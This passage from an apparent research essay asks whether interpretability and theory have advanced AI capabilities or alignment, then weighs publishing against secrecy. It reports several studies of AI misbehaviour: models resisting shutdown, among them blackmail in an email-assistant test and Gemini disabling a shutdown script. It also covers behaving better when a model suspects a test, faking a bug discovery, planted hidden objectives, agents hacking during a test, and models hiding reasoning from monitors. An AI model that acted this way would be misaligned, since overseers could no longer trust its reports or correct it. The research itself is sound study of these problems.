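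The Tensor Programs theory explains training, but it explains little about a trained model's goals or reasoning. This fits well with Ngo's prediction that research on optimisers would mostly lead to better optimisers. It also fits a weaker version of the claim that scale matters most, because the theory was useful mainly to people about to train large models.

### Using interpretability to guide training

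Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them more directly. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, co-founder Eric Ho describes a future in which developers could use a detailed view of a model's insides to debug it, edit it, control its training and copy only the wanted behaviours into a smaller model. He expects such tools to help people discover better methods for training and efficiency as well as alignment. Ho compares these tools to the microscope, which mattered less for diagnosing patients than for giving people a deeper understanding of biology, which led to new methods.

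The essay mostly describes aims rather than results. Goodfire published a concrete example in February 2026, in *Features as Rewards*. Goodfire's researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when the model was probably making something up. They then used the probes' outputs as rewards to train the model to correct or withdraw doubtful claims. They reported that the resulting version of Google's Gemma 3 12B was 58% less likely to hallucinate when run with the probes, and did about as well as before on standard tests.

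The causal link is direct because the reward came from inside the model. But a probe requires much less understanding than the account of induction heads. It shows that some pattern of activity accompanies false statements, and researchers can use it without knowing how the model produces the pattern or the statements. The gain is also hard to classify. It would count as safety progress under Hendrycks's before-and-after comparison, because honesty improved and general ability didn't. But a company would still find a more accurate model easier to sell, just as reinforcement learning from human feedback made models easier to sell.

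An example from one fairly small model doesn't show that companies train their largest models this way. Ho guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time, so the lack of large results until recently may be partly due to how few people were working on it.

### Comparison with other sources of progress

These gains look small next to the total. One widely used estimate is that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much worse the models got. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other papers that the remaining ones explained less than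 another tenfold. Together these explain less than a 100-fold gain, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

Much of the missing gain appeared when the researchers compared designs at different scales. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, grew with computing power. Extrapolating to the largest models, they could account for a gain of about 6,900 times, most of it from the switch to transformers. Researchers made that switch in 2017, years before anyone discovered induction heads. They thought attention should help because it connects distant words directly, but they had no detailed account of how trained transformers would use it.

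This limits how much interpretability can have contributed to the gains of that period. H3 was published only in December 2022, and no leading model had used a design from its family by the end of 2023. The result also makes small experiments hard to interpret. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in a small test, and that this advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. After five such increases, it would be 64 times as efficient. Another design might have the same advantage in the small test and lose it completely by that scale. We can't tell from Fu and colleagues' comparison at 125 million parameters which of these H3 would have resembled.

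These findings largely support Pachocki's view that new algorithms are discoveries along the path of scaling, since the most important algorithm of the period was the one that made best use of scale. Pachocki also helped test the Tensor Programs rules, which let people choose a huge model's settings in advance. The theory behind those rules is arguably a discovery along that path too, since scaling made the problem worth solving, but finding it took mathematical understanding as well as computers.

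A commenter on the 2023 case study was asked which changes to the structure of networks, besides attention, had survived scaling. He or she named three: connections that let information skip layers, better ways of representing word order, and a method of keeping signals at a stable size. K3 already departs from two of these. It replaces the ordinary skip connections with ones that let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers, and Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that it has no explicit representation of word order.

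### What the public record can't show

Most of this evidence comes from people who published their designs, so it could miss interpretability findings that companies have used privately. OpenAI took more than a year to release a product based on its first results on reasoning models, and a company could use an interpretability finding privately for as long. Companies have little reason to announce such a finding, and a competitor might not be able to tell from the finished model that it had been used.

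Citations are an unreliable guide to influence, and can make interpretability look more or less important than it was. Fu and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues, but they might have chosen similar tasks anyway. Citations also miss some influence. An engineer might learn how to think about attention from a paper on induction heads, then design something better two years later without citing it.

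The record is also too short to rule out the rare, large effects that Hobbhahn and Chan expect. If one interpretability finding in 50 led to a major advance and the rest did almost nothing, there would still be about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that 20 findings in a row included no major advance.

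## What understanding has done for alignment so far

Developers can learn a lot about a model by testing how it behaves, so understanding has helped alignment only where it let them find or fix something those tests would have missed. This is hard to judge for an ordinary model because nobody knows everything that is wrong with it, so researchers sometimes plant a fault in a model and see who can find it.

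### Searching for planted faults

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective. They trained it to believe that reward models, the networks that score answers in place of human judges in RLHF, have certain biases, such as rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They also trained it to cater to those biases without telling the user. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. The three that could examine its internal activity and search its training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send it prompts and read the answers, did not.

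Interpretability may not explain the difference, because the three teams had two advantages over the fourth. They used interpretability, but they also searched the training data, which included documents describing the biases. Searching the data doesn't require knowing how networks work. Marks and colleagues also introduced a purely behavioural method, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. A model that has learned to conceal something when it writes as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user.

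*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on 56 models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with documents that describe it and in others with conversations that demonstrate it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

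| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

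The three best tools all work from outside the model, and without the second model's help they did no better than ordinary chat. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it, but they made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. The model in Marks and colleagues' experiment had also learned from documents, so it may have been unusually easy to interpret.

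The investigator agent was part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool produced the right evidence, the agent sometimes failed to use it, either because it couldn't tell the evidence from noise or because it drew no conclusion from it. Their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. A better one might get more out of the same tools, but presumably also out of the behavioural ones.

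### Tests that a model recognises

Interpretability has been more useful where behavioural tests stopped working. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it ran its existing alignment tests, and the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says the rate dropped because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used interpretability to weaken the model's awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%.

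They did this by *steering*, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers typically record the activity on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they look like a test, and average the differences to get a direction *v*. They then replace the activity *h* with *h* − α*v*, where α sets the strength of the change.

Testers can often find a suspicion of being tested in the model's written reasoning, but they can't see from it how the model would behave without that suspicion. A test realistic enough to go unrecognised would show this, but such tests get harder to build as models improve. In this case, interpretability added something that the available tests did not. It took very little understanding, because Lindsey's team needed only a direction that correlated with the suspicion and didn't have to know how the suspicion arose.

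### Thoughts a model could put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal representations that a model is ready to talk about. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect the words the model produces, immediately or later on. The central quantity is

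*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

where *h* is the activity at the chosen layer and *h*_final is the activity at the last layer, at the same token or any later one. The average covers a thousand texts, so that *J* captures what the activity generally disposes the model to say and not what it happens to say in one context. To read the activity at some point, the researchers multiply it by *J* and turn the result into a score for every token, as the model itself does at its last layer. The highest scores give a short list of words.

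These words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done". The representations of these words make up a small part of the model's activity. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still produced fluent text but had trouble with complex reasoning. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in these representations at a time. Gurnee and colleagues compare these findings to theories of conscious access in people, but take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

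They also used the lens on a test in which the model, working as an email assistant, learns that the executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lists contained "leverage", "survival" and "threatening", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for about 27 words like "fake" and "fictional". The model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

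The model's reasoning now treated the shutdown as real, which suggests that the intervention did not worsen its behaviour simply by disturbing it. In most runs the model still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. So its good behaviour had depended partly on suspecting a test and partly on something more reassuring, and the earlier score of zero did not distinguish the two.

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, before the model's release in 2026. In one transcript, the model fails to find a bug in some code, so it inserts a bug and presents it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan, and "fake" before it had written anything about deception. The auditors could already see the false bug in the transcript, but the lens added evidence that the model was representing the bug as fake, which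 helps to distinguish deceit from a mistake.

The lens also picked up traces of the objective that Marks and colleagues had planted. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the researchers asked the model for a simple multiplication, and they never appeared in a similar model without the objective. Neither word appeared with an older lens, which reads the middle layers as though they were the last one. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to look for. An investigator who didn't would have seen them among words like "chat" and "assistant", and might not have realized they mattered.

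The most interesting result tests a prediction that if a model reasons using representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on ethical reflections. The model then behaved better on tasks without interruptions, and removing the newly learned representations undid most of the improvement. This meets the standard for understanding used here better than the steering of Sonnet 4.5, because the researchers predicted an effect they hadn't directly trained. It is also closer to an alignment method than most of what interpretability has produced, apart from the training with probes described earlier.

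A model isn't necessarily safe just because the lens finds nothing worrying. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might not involve the representations it reads, just as ordinary grammar doesn't.

### Sparse autoencoders

For several years, many interpretability researchers hoped for something more complete. Because of superposition, in which concepts overlap, reading a network's neurons one at a time doesn't work. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the concepts again. It turns the activity *x* into a long list of feature strengths *f*, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activity from that list. In the basic version, training minimises

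‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λΣ*f*ᵢ

where *x̂* is the rebuilt activity. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers then look at the texts that make each feature active and try to name it. If the features corresponded to concepts and the list was complete, an auditor could in principle go through it and look for dangerous ones.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the method did anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. The task was to detect prompts with harmful intent. To make it difficult, they included harmful prompts with jailbreaks and harmless prompts that paired alarming text with an innocent request, such as counting its words. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 examples, then tested them on harmful prompts with new jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked alarming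 in new ways.

The simple method was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activity and flags harmful intent if the sum is high enough. It was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. The best single feature from the autoencoder couldn't fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe that saw only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

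The researchers had expected the opposite, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. The features did help them spot accidental patterns in their data, such as a difference in how often prompts ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports similar results on this kind of task with simple methods. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

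The comparison with probes is somewhat unfair to autoencoders, because training a probe requires knowing what to look for and collecting labelled examples of it, whereas an autoencoder might find something nobody had thought of. DeepMind's team still valued autoencoders for this kind of discovery, and cited Marks and colleagues' experiment as an example. But *AuditBench* tests exactly that, and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

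### The pragmatic turn

DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and later in 2025 it stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that anything close to that still seems far out of reach. The team now picks problems that matter for AGI safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for each one, and tries the simplest methods first. Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring.

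Sometimes the simplest way to understand a model's behaviour is to read its reasoning and change its prompt, without looking inside the model. Researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. They read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that the shutdown came first, it always complied. They had understood the behaviour well enough to predict what would change it.

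Ngo objected in the comments that people can almost never say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. He asks readers to imagine Newton trying to predict what mechanics would do for the world before he had invented it. He worries that a generation of researchers is giving up on understanding intelligence without knowing what it is giving up. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that many people think these can reduce the risk a lot. The essay accepts that basic science might produce the largest insights. It argues for pragmatism partly because researchers enjoy curiosity-driven work and so already do more of it than it is worth.

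The record so far favours DeepMind's team, partly because the record is short. People can see the value of a small improvement within months, while the work Ngo defends might show no results for years and then matter enormously. But people who want to align systems that may arrive soon can't wait as long as the physicists did.

### A critique and its author's review

Long before DeepMind changed direction, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that interpretability probably wouldn't do much for safety. He later revisited his claims for LessWrong's review of 2023 posts.

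| Claim in 2023 | His later verdict |
|---|---|
| Whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it | Basically right so far, but uncertain |
| Interpretability doesn't reliably predict what future systems will be like | Held up |
| Using interpretability to audit models for deception is out of reach | Too strong, though audits without it are much simpler for now |
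| Interpretability can give people a false sense of control | Mostly held up |
| Interpretability will be too dangerous to publish once it becomes useful | Probably wrong |

He had become more hopeful, mainly because sparse autoencoders worked better than he had expected and researchers had made progress in steering models. He still doubted that anyone could show a model to be safe by listing its features. A *sleeper agent* is a model that misbehaves only when it meets a particular trigger. If researchers train an autoencoder on text without the trigger, it may not find a feature for the misbehaviour, so the list can look complete even though that feature is missing. He also pointed out that a feature for lying might only mean that the model represents the concept of lying.

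Later evidence is mixed. DeepMind's negative results, published after this review, weaken one of his reasons for becoming more hopeful. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 is a fairly good counterexample to his first claim, since ordinary tests had given the wrong answer. But *AuditBench* supports that claim for the task of finding hidden behaviour. Both the audit and DeepMind's probes also relied on finding a single direction, which requires much less than what he criticised people for promising.

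### The record of theory

Agent foundations has no successes of this practical kind. Logical induction showed a way to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. But no result in agent foundations is publicly known to have changed how a company trains a deployed system.

Pachocki describes the two main kinds of alignment training in current use, neither of which needs a theory of how intelligence works. In the first, developers train a model to achieve goals, and usually another AI system checks whether its actions fit a written set of principles and adjusts the reward. This works well on average, but depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. In the second, developers draw on what the model has learned from human writing, by giving it texts that encourage good behaviour or by bringing out the better-behaved characters it can imitate. Pachocki says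 that enough further training on very hard objectives can undo this, because the model learns to adapt its good-sounding thoughts to fit the goal. He also says that concrete progress on alignment, such as training on human feedback, has generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole.

Theory may have had more influence on what developers look for. Theorists, including some at MIRI, argued long ago that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Developers now routinely test whether models resist shutdown, as in the cases of Gemini and the email assistant. Knowing what to test for is useful, but someone who had never read the theory might have got the idea for this test from science fiction.

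Ngo says that Yudkowsky and various others no longer find it plausible that people will make the kind of fundamental scientific progress on intelligence they once hoped for. Ngo disagrees, but there are few practical results to support his view.

#### The Alignment Research Center

The most ambitious programme still under way, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lies between theory and interpretability. ARC, a non-profit that Christiano founded and now leads again, wants mathematical explanations of why trained networks behave as they do. Researchers would use these explanations to predict how a model will behave in new situations, then use the predictions to train it better.

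A simple program shows why this could be worth more than testing. Suppose it sounds an alarm only if 20 independent coin flips all come up heads. Running it a thousand times would almost certainly never trigger the alarm, but someone who understood the code could calculate the chance, 1 in 2²⁰ or about one in a million, without running it. ARC would like to do something similar for rare misbehaviour in a neural network. For instance, an explanation of why a model answers truthfully in training might reveal that it does so only when it detects signs that it is in training.

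The programme assumes that everything a computation reliably does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, so that if training can produce a capable network, a similar automatic search can explain it. He gives this less than an even chance. Overall, he puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Nobody is close to achieving them yet. For example, the only way to find out how often a current model solves randomly generated simple maths problems is to run it and count.

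Christiano, the best-known advocate of doing without a new theory of intelligence, has moved some way towards MIRI's view of what is missing. He now says that he underrated scientific understanding when he proposed prosaic alignment in 2016, and that it should make up the large majority of alignment work. But he still thinks existing methods are more likely than not to hold up until AI is broadly superhuman. He also wants explanations of particular networks, and he expects machines to find them.

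### Monitoring without a theory of generalisation

OpenAI has to train its models without such explanations. Pachocki argued in September 2026 that, because there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation, checking whether alignment techniques have worked is for now arguably more important than the techniques themselves. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. They kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that plainly went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere, and nobody had a theory for predicting which lessons would carry over.

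OpenAI mainly checks its models by monitoring the reasoning they write before they answer. The company still tries not to train that reasoning directly, so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki says this monitoring is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

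This is good evidence that alignment needs more understanding than people have. The head of research at a leading company has little to gain by saying that he can't predict how its models will generalise and is losing his best way to monitor them. His statement also fits the asymmetry argument, since the company meanwhile kept making its models more capable.

It is much weaker evidence that people can get the understanding they need. Pachocki compares the study of networks to neuroscience, where researchers discover many small mechanisms but can't fully explain the whole. Trained networks might be like that. He hopes to improve monitoring by giving monitors access to a model's internal activity, which could work even if the monitors remain as crude as probes. Tools like the Jacobian lens may also become more valuable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. If these methods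 are good enough, developers can manage for longer without a theory. Otherwise, it matters a lot whether Pachocki is right that a theory will probably have to wait for more powerful AI. Christiano is betting that it won't have to, and thinks that if ARC's approach fails, there is a good chance he will know within a year.

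## Publish, share selectively or keep secret

If ARC or anyone else finds a good way to explain trained networks, they will have to decide whether to publish it, share it with a few people they trust, or keep it secret. Interpretability researchers have usually published their work. MIRI kept most of its work private from 2018, so people can compare what it expected from secrecy with what happened.

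### What researchers gain by publishing

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, by Hobbhahn and Chan, lists the usual benefits of publishing. If alignment is hard, many people will probably have to combine their work, so they need to be able to read each other's results. Publishing also reaches newcomers, who rarely see the private documents that established researchers share. Publications help people get jobs and grants, and help other machine-learning researchers find out that the field exists. Finally, people check their work more carefully when they expect strangers to read it, and those readers find mistakes that the authors missed.

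The history of sparse autoencoders shows the value of outside criticism. Because the methods for training them were public, three separate groups could test them in different ways, and all reported serious weaknesses. A closed group relying on autoencoders for its plans might have taken much longer to discover these weaknesses.

A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* thinks people underestimate the downside of secrecy because they picture interpretability as a search for one big insight. Interpretability also produces tools, which get better because people use them. Cars improved through thousands of small changes, and deep learning libraries improved in the same way, as users complained, corrected the documentation and rewrote the parts that didn't work. A small group can keep a single insight private and still use it, but if alignment depends on a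 toolkit that everyone who trains a model uses, a private version will probably stay bad.

The main drawback of publishing is that nobody can take a finding back, because someone will have copied it or will remember it. Hobbhahn and Chan also describe a problem unrelated to capabilities. If auditors publish their tests for deception, developers may train a model until it passes, and the model may still deceive people in ways the tests don't cover. Future models may also read about the tests. They therefore want people to keep some tests in reserve. This is a good reason to hide particular tests, but a weaker reason to hide the science behind them.

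### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 Nate Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI worried that its ideas might help capabilities, and it also hoped that secrecy would speed up its own work. Its researchers were in a hurry, and explaining and defending half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time. Soares also said that fear of helping capabilities had been getting in the way of thinking. Many researchers avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't worked out, and they usually hadn't because it takes a lot of effort. He thought these might include most of the deep ideas they needed.

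MIRI had tried retreats and designated rooms where everyone understood that no idea would be shared outside the group without a long process and everyone's active support. Researchers, including Soares, reported that they thought more freely there and that their brainstorming went further. The new policy extended this to most of the institute's work. People could discuss an idea with colleagues first and wait until someone wanted to release it to consider whether that was safe.

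These reports are believable, but they are weak evidence that secrecy produces better research. The researchers knew what the rooms were for, and Soares doesn't describe any comparison of the results. Some of the benefit may have come from having no audience. Soares says start-up founders find it easier to concentrate when they work in secret, and that early scientific work has often come from isolated people. Researchers who only need to be left alone for a while can publish later.

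Secrecy let MIRI's researchers speak freely to each other, but it also meant they had to be careful what they said to everyone else. A commenter on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which shared MIRI's announcement, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing how to prevent certain attacks in case they give someone the idea. The commenter said that keeping what you think separate from what you discuss has a real downside.

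Soares expected the policy to have serious drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and would get less criticism from visitors and scholars elsewhere. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved funding. Other researchers would miss ideas that could have helped them, though this worried him less, since few people seemed to be using MIRI's ideas. He planned to make up for some of the lost recruitment, but expected most of the other drawbacks to remain in full. He also noted that the longer MIRI waited to release a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to duplicate it.

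Readers of Bensinger's post raised some of the same problems. A doctoral student studying how to limit an AI system's impact feared spending a dissertation on something MIRI had already worked out, but thought the policy might still be right. Another reader pointed out that many of the people who would eventually make the breakthroughs hadn't entered the field yet and were preparing by reading MIRI's work. This reader suggested that MIRI post even rough notes once it was confident they were safe.

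A third reader saw some value in separate teams. NASA has sometimes had three teams write the same program independently, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Isolated alignment groups might also avoid copying each other's errors. But NASA runs the three programs together and takes a majority vote, while groups that never show each other their work duplicate it without being able to compare results.

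### What became of the research

In its review of 2018, MIRI described progress on its new research as steady and significant, though slower than it would have liked. Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, had predicted the year's progress in five areas, but more of the work stayed private than he expected. The public results matched his predictions in two areas and fell short in three. MIRI warned that this comparison left out too much of its work to measure its overall progress. It then stopped making such predictions because it couldn't tell what it would disclose the following year, so outsiders lost one of their few ways to judge it.

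MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that its private search for an alternative to gradient descent, the research Soares had been most excited about, had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to different experiments.

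The shortage of money Soares had feared doesn't seem to have happened in those two years. Donors gave MIRI more than $6 million in 2020, and it decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser. The loss of outside criticism is harder to assess. An outsider might have spotted a flaw in the theory in 2018, or might have misunderstood it and wasted the researchers' time. Many open research programmes also fail, so the failure doesn't show that secrecy caused it.

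But secrecy made the failure less useful. When an open project fails, other people can look for the mistake and avoid repeating it. In this case, even Soares couldn't say which of three explanations was right, and nobody outside had the material to help him. The project also never produced the new foundations that MIRI feared might help capabilities. Secrecy may still have been a sensible precaution, but it deprived MIRI of criticism and collaboration that it might have needed.

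MIRI later made a much bigger change to its strategy. According to the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, it now puts policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and it wants governments to agree to stop the race to build more powerful AI. One reader welcomed the change, arguing that if people can't speed up alignment, they have to slow down capabilities, but wondered whether researchers hired for their technical knowledge would be good at politics.

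### What a closed group may be planning

Wei Dai, who has taken part in these debates since the early 2000s, objects to MIRI's plan from before the secrecy, in about 2013, to build a world-altering AI system itself. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he argues that people had good reasons to reject this plan even then. He says a small team would probably have missed some safety problems, and could never have been justifiably confident that it had found them all. If the plan had worked, it would have given a few people enormous power, which most of the world would never have agreed to. He also thinks the plan predictably encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

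People who knew MIRI dispute how much of this was its plan. One commenter, who had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade, remembers them mainly trying to solve alignment, build a public field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. The same commenter understands the four or five confidential years much less well, and thinks the plan to build an AI system may have been more important then. Another doubts that anyone founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, since DeepMind took a very different technical approach and its founders probably didn't expect MIRI to build anything powerful.

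MIRI's public post *Friendly AI research as effective altruism* (2013) partly supports Dai. It reports that the institute revised its bylaws that year to include, "as necessary", building a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals. The wording was a compromise. According to the post, Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or something equivalent, building such a system, while the post's author hoped this wouldn't be necessary. By 2018 Soares was describing a different aim, which was to pass on what MIRI learned to whoever would need it before AGI arrived.

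Under any plan for closed research, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a group is hiding its findings so that nobody builds AGI too soon or so that it can build AGI first. MIRI's researchers may have been sincere, but outsiders had to rely on their word and on bylaws that allowed for either aim. In his comments for Hobbhahn and Chan, Casper suggests that people who do risky work should have no financial stake in its success. That would remove one motive for misusing the knowledge, but someone could still want to build AGI first because they believed they would be more careful than anyone else.

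### Sharing with a chosen group

Several proposals try to keep some of the benefits of criticism without giving developers the findings. Hobbhahn and Chan list four possible audiences for a result, from smallest to largest: a few trusted people who receive a private document, the readers of a specialist forum, anyone who looks through preprints, and the people who attend a large conference. They suggest that work that could do a lot for capabilities should at first go only to the trusted few, while safer work could go straight to the larger audiences. They think the riskiest results are new insights into how networks work, because these can change how people design or train them. They worry less about probes, and hardly at all about further examples of a known mechanism.

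By this rule, Olsson and colleagues should probably have sent their work on induction heads to a few people first. But the rule includes no test for when such a finding becomes safe to release, and the small group might have held on to it for years. The rule also depends on judging a finding's uses in advance, which Ngo doubts people can do.

Conjecture, a for-profit company founded to work on alignment, published its internal rules for hazardous information in 2022. Under these rules, secret information is for named individuals, private information for a defined group, and public information for anyone. Written rules like these help employees know what they may discuss, and publishing them lets outsiders see what the company has promised, though not whether it keeps the promise.

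Soares would like researchers from many organisations to form a network whose members share freely with each other and commit not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. Such a network could provide far more criticism than a single institute. He told Hobbhahn and Chan that, if he had magical powers of coordination, he would close a large and thriving interpretability community to the rest of the world until people understood intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely.

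If a group shares research selectively, someone has to decide who may join and what happens to members who break its rules. Bushnaq wanted groups to agree on rules early, perhaps with confidentiality agreements based on honour, because they might lose time if they waited until they had something to hide. A commenter on Soares's essay suggested a central list of trusted people and a forum off the public internet. Payor imagined a website where authors choose their readers and the readers promise not to use the work for capabilities without permission, but he couldn't picture it working. Such a promise would be very hard to enforce. A group might be able to show that someone passed on a document, but it could hardly prove that an engineer designed a better network because of something she read two years earlier.

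Another commenter worried that if the people who take the risk seriously stop sharing their findings, the fastest progress may come from teams that share everything and believe that more capable systems will align themselves. This matters less if those teams need the hidden findings to make progress. Otherwise, the network's main effect is to remove cautious people from the public discussion.

#### How much depends on leaks

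The earlier model of publication can be extended to closed sharing. In that model, publishing the last missing piece of a powerful system reduced slack by 0.4 years on average. Now suppose that its discoverers share it only with a closed group. Fewer alignment researchers see it, so the chance that it saves them a year falls from 50% to 30%. Developers still have a 60% chance of using it to bring AGI forward by 18 months, but only if it leaks, which has a 20% chance. Slack then changes by

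0.3 × 1 − (0.2 × 0.6) × 1.5 = +0.12 years.

Closed sharing is therefore better than publishing, and better than telling nobody, which would leave slack unchanged. But the result depends on the leak rate.

| Chance of a leak | Alignment brought forward | AGI brought forward | Change in slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 years | 0.09 years | +0.21 years |
| 20% | 0.3 years | 0.18 years | +0.12 years |
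| One in three | 0.3 years | 0.3 years | 0 |
| 50% | 0.3 years | 0.45 years | −0.15 years |

A network of the size Soares wants would have trouble staying in the top half of the table. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking the finding, a group of 22 has about a 20% chance of a leak, and a group of 41 has about a 34% chance. Extra members also make it more likely that someone will use the finding well, so a larger group can still be better, but only if they add more to alignment than to the risk.

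The table assumes that a leak happens immediately. If the finding leaks after a year, it brings AGI forward by only six months, since someone else would have found it six months later anyway. Slack would then rise by 0.15 years even with a 50% chance of a leak. So a group that holds the last missing piece may only need to keep it secret for a year or so. By contrast, hardly anyone else was looking for MIRI's theories, so a leak could have made a difference for many years, and MIRI would have had to keep them secret for just as long.

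### When publication helps defenders more

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, study the similar decision of whether to publish research that people could misuse. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. They also ask whether publication would lead more people to work on a defence, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard that defence would be to spread.

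Computer security experts often favour disclosing software flaws because attackers may find them anyway, and the maker can usually fix them and send the fix to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against simply copying this practice. If someone publishes a method for writing convincing fake news, for example, nobody can send out an update that stops readers from being fooled.

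The answers to their questions depend on the finding. Fu and colleagues were well placed to use the work on induction heads, but auditors could do little with it at the time because there was no known danger for them to fix. Lindsey's team found that Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when steering made it less aware of being tested. Publishing this warns other companies that good test results may be misleading. Companies with access to their models' internal activity can copy the check fairly easily, and it doesn't obviously help them build a stronger model. So the case for publishing seems good for the steering result and less clear for the work on induction heads.

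The comparison with attackers and defenders is imperfect because criminals who exploit a flaw and programmers who repair it are usually different people, while a company that builds AGI has to do most of the work of aligning it. A closed group with an alignment method would therefore have to release at least the parts that developers need, and hope that these didn't reveal too much about the rest.

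### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Physicists faced a similar decision just before the Second World War. After the discovery of nuclear fission, Leo Szilard realised that if each fission released enough neutrons to cause more than one further fission, the process could sustain itself and perhaps power a bomb. In early 1939 he asked colleagues in America and Europe not to publish their measurements. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, partly because the American press had already reported related work. In April the group published its estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission, and American physicists then published their own results. Within days of the French paper, German scientists were writing to their government about the uses of nuclear energy.

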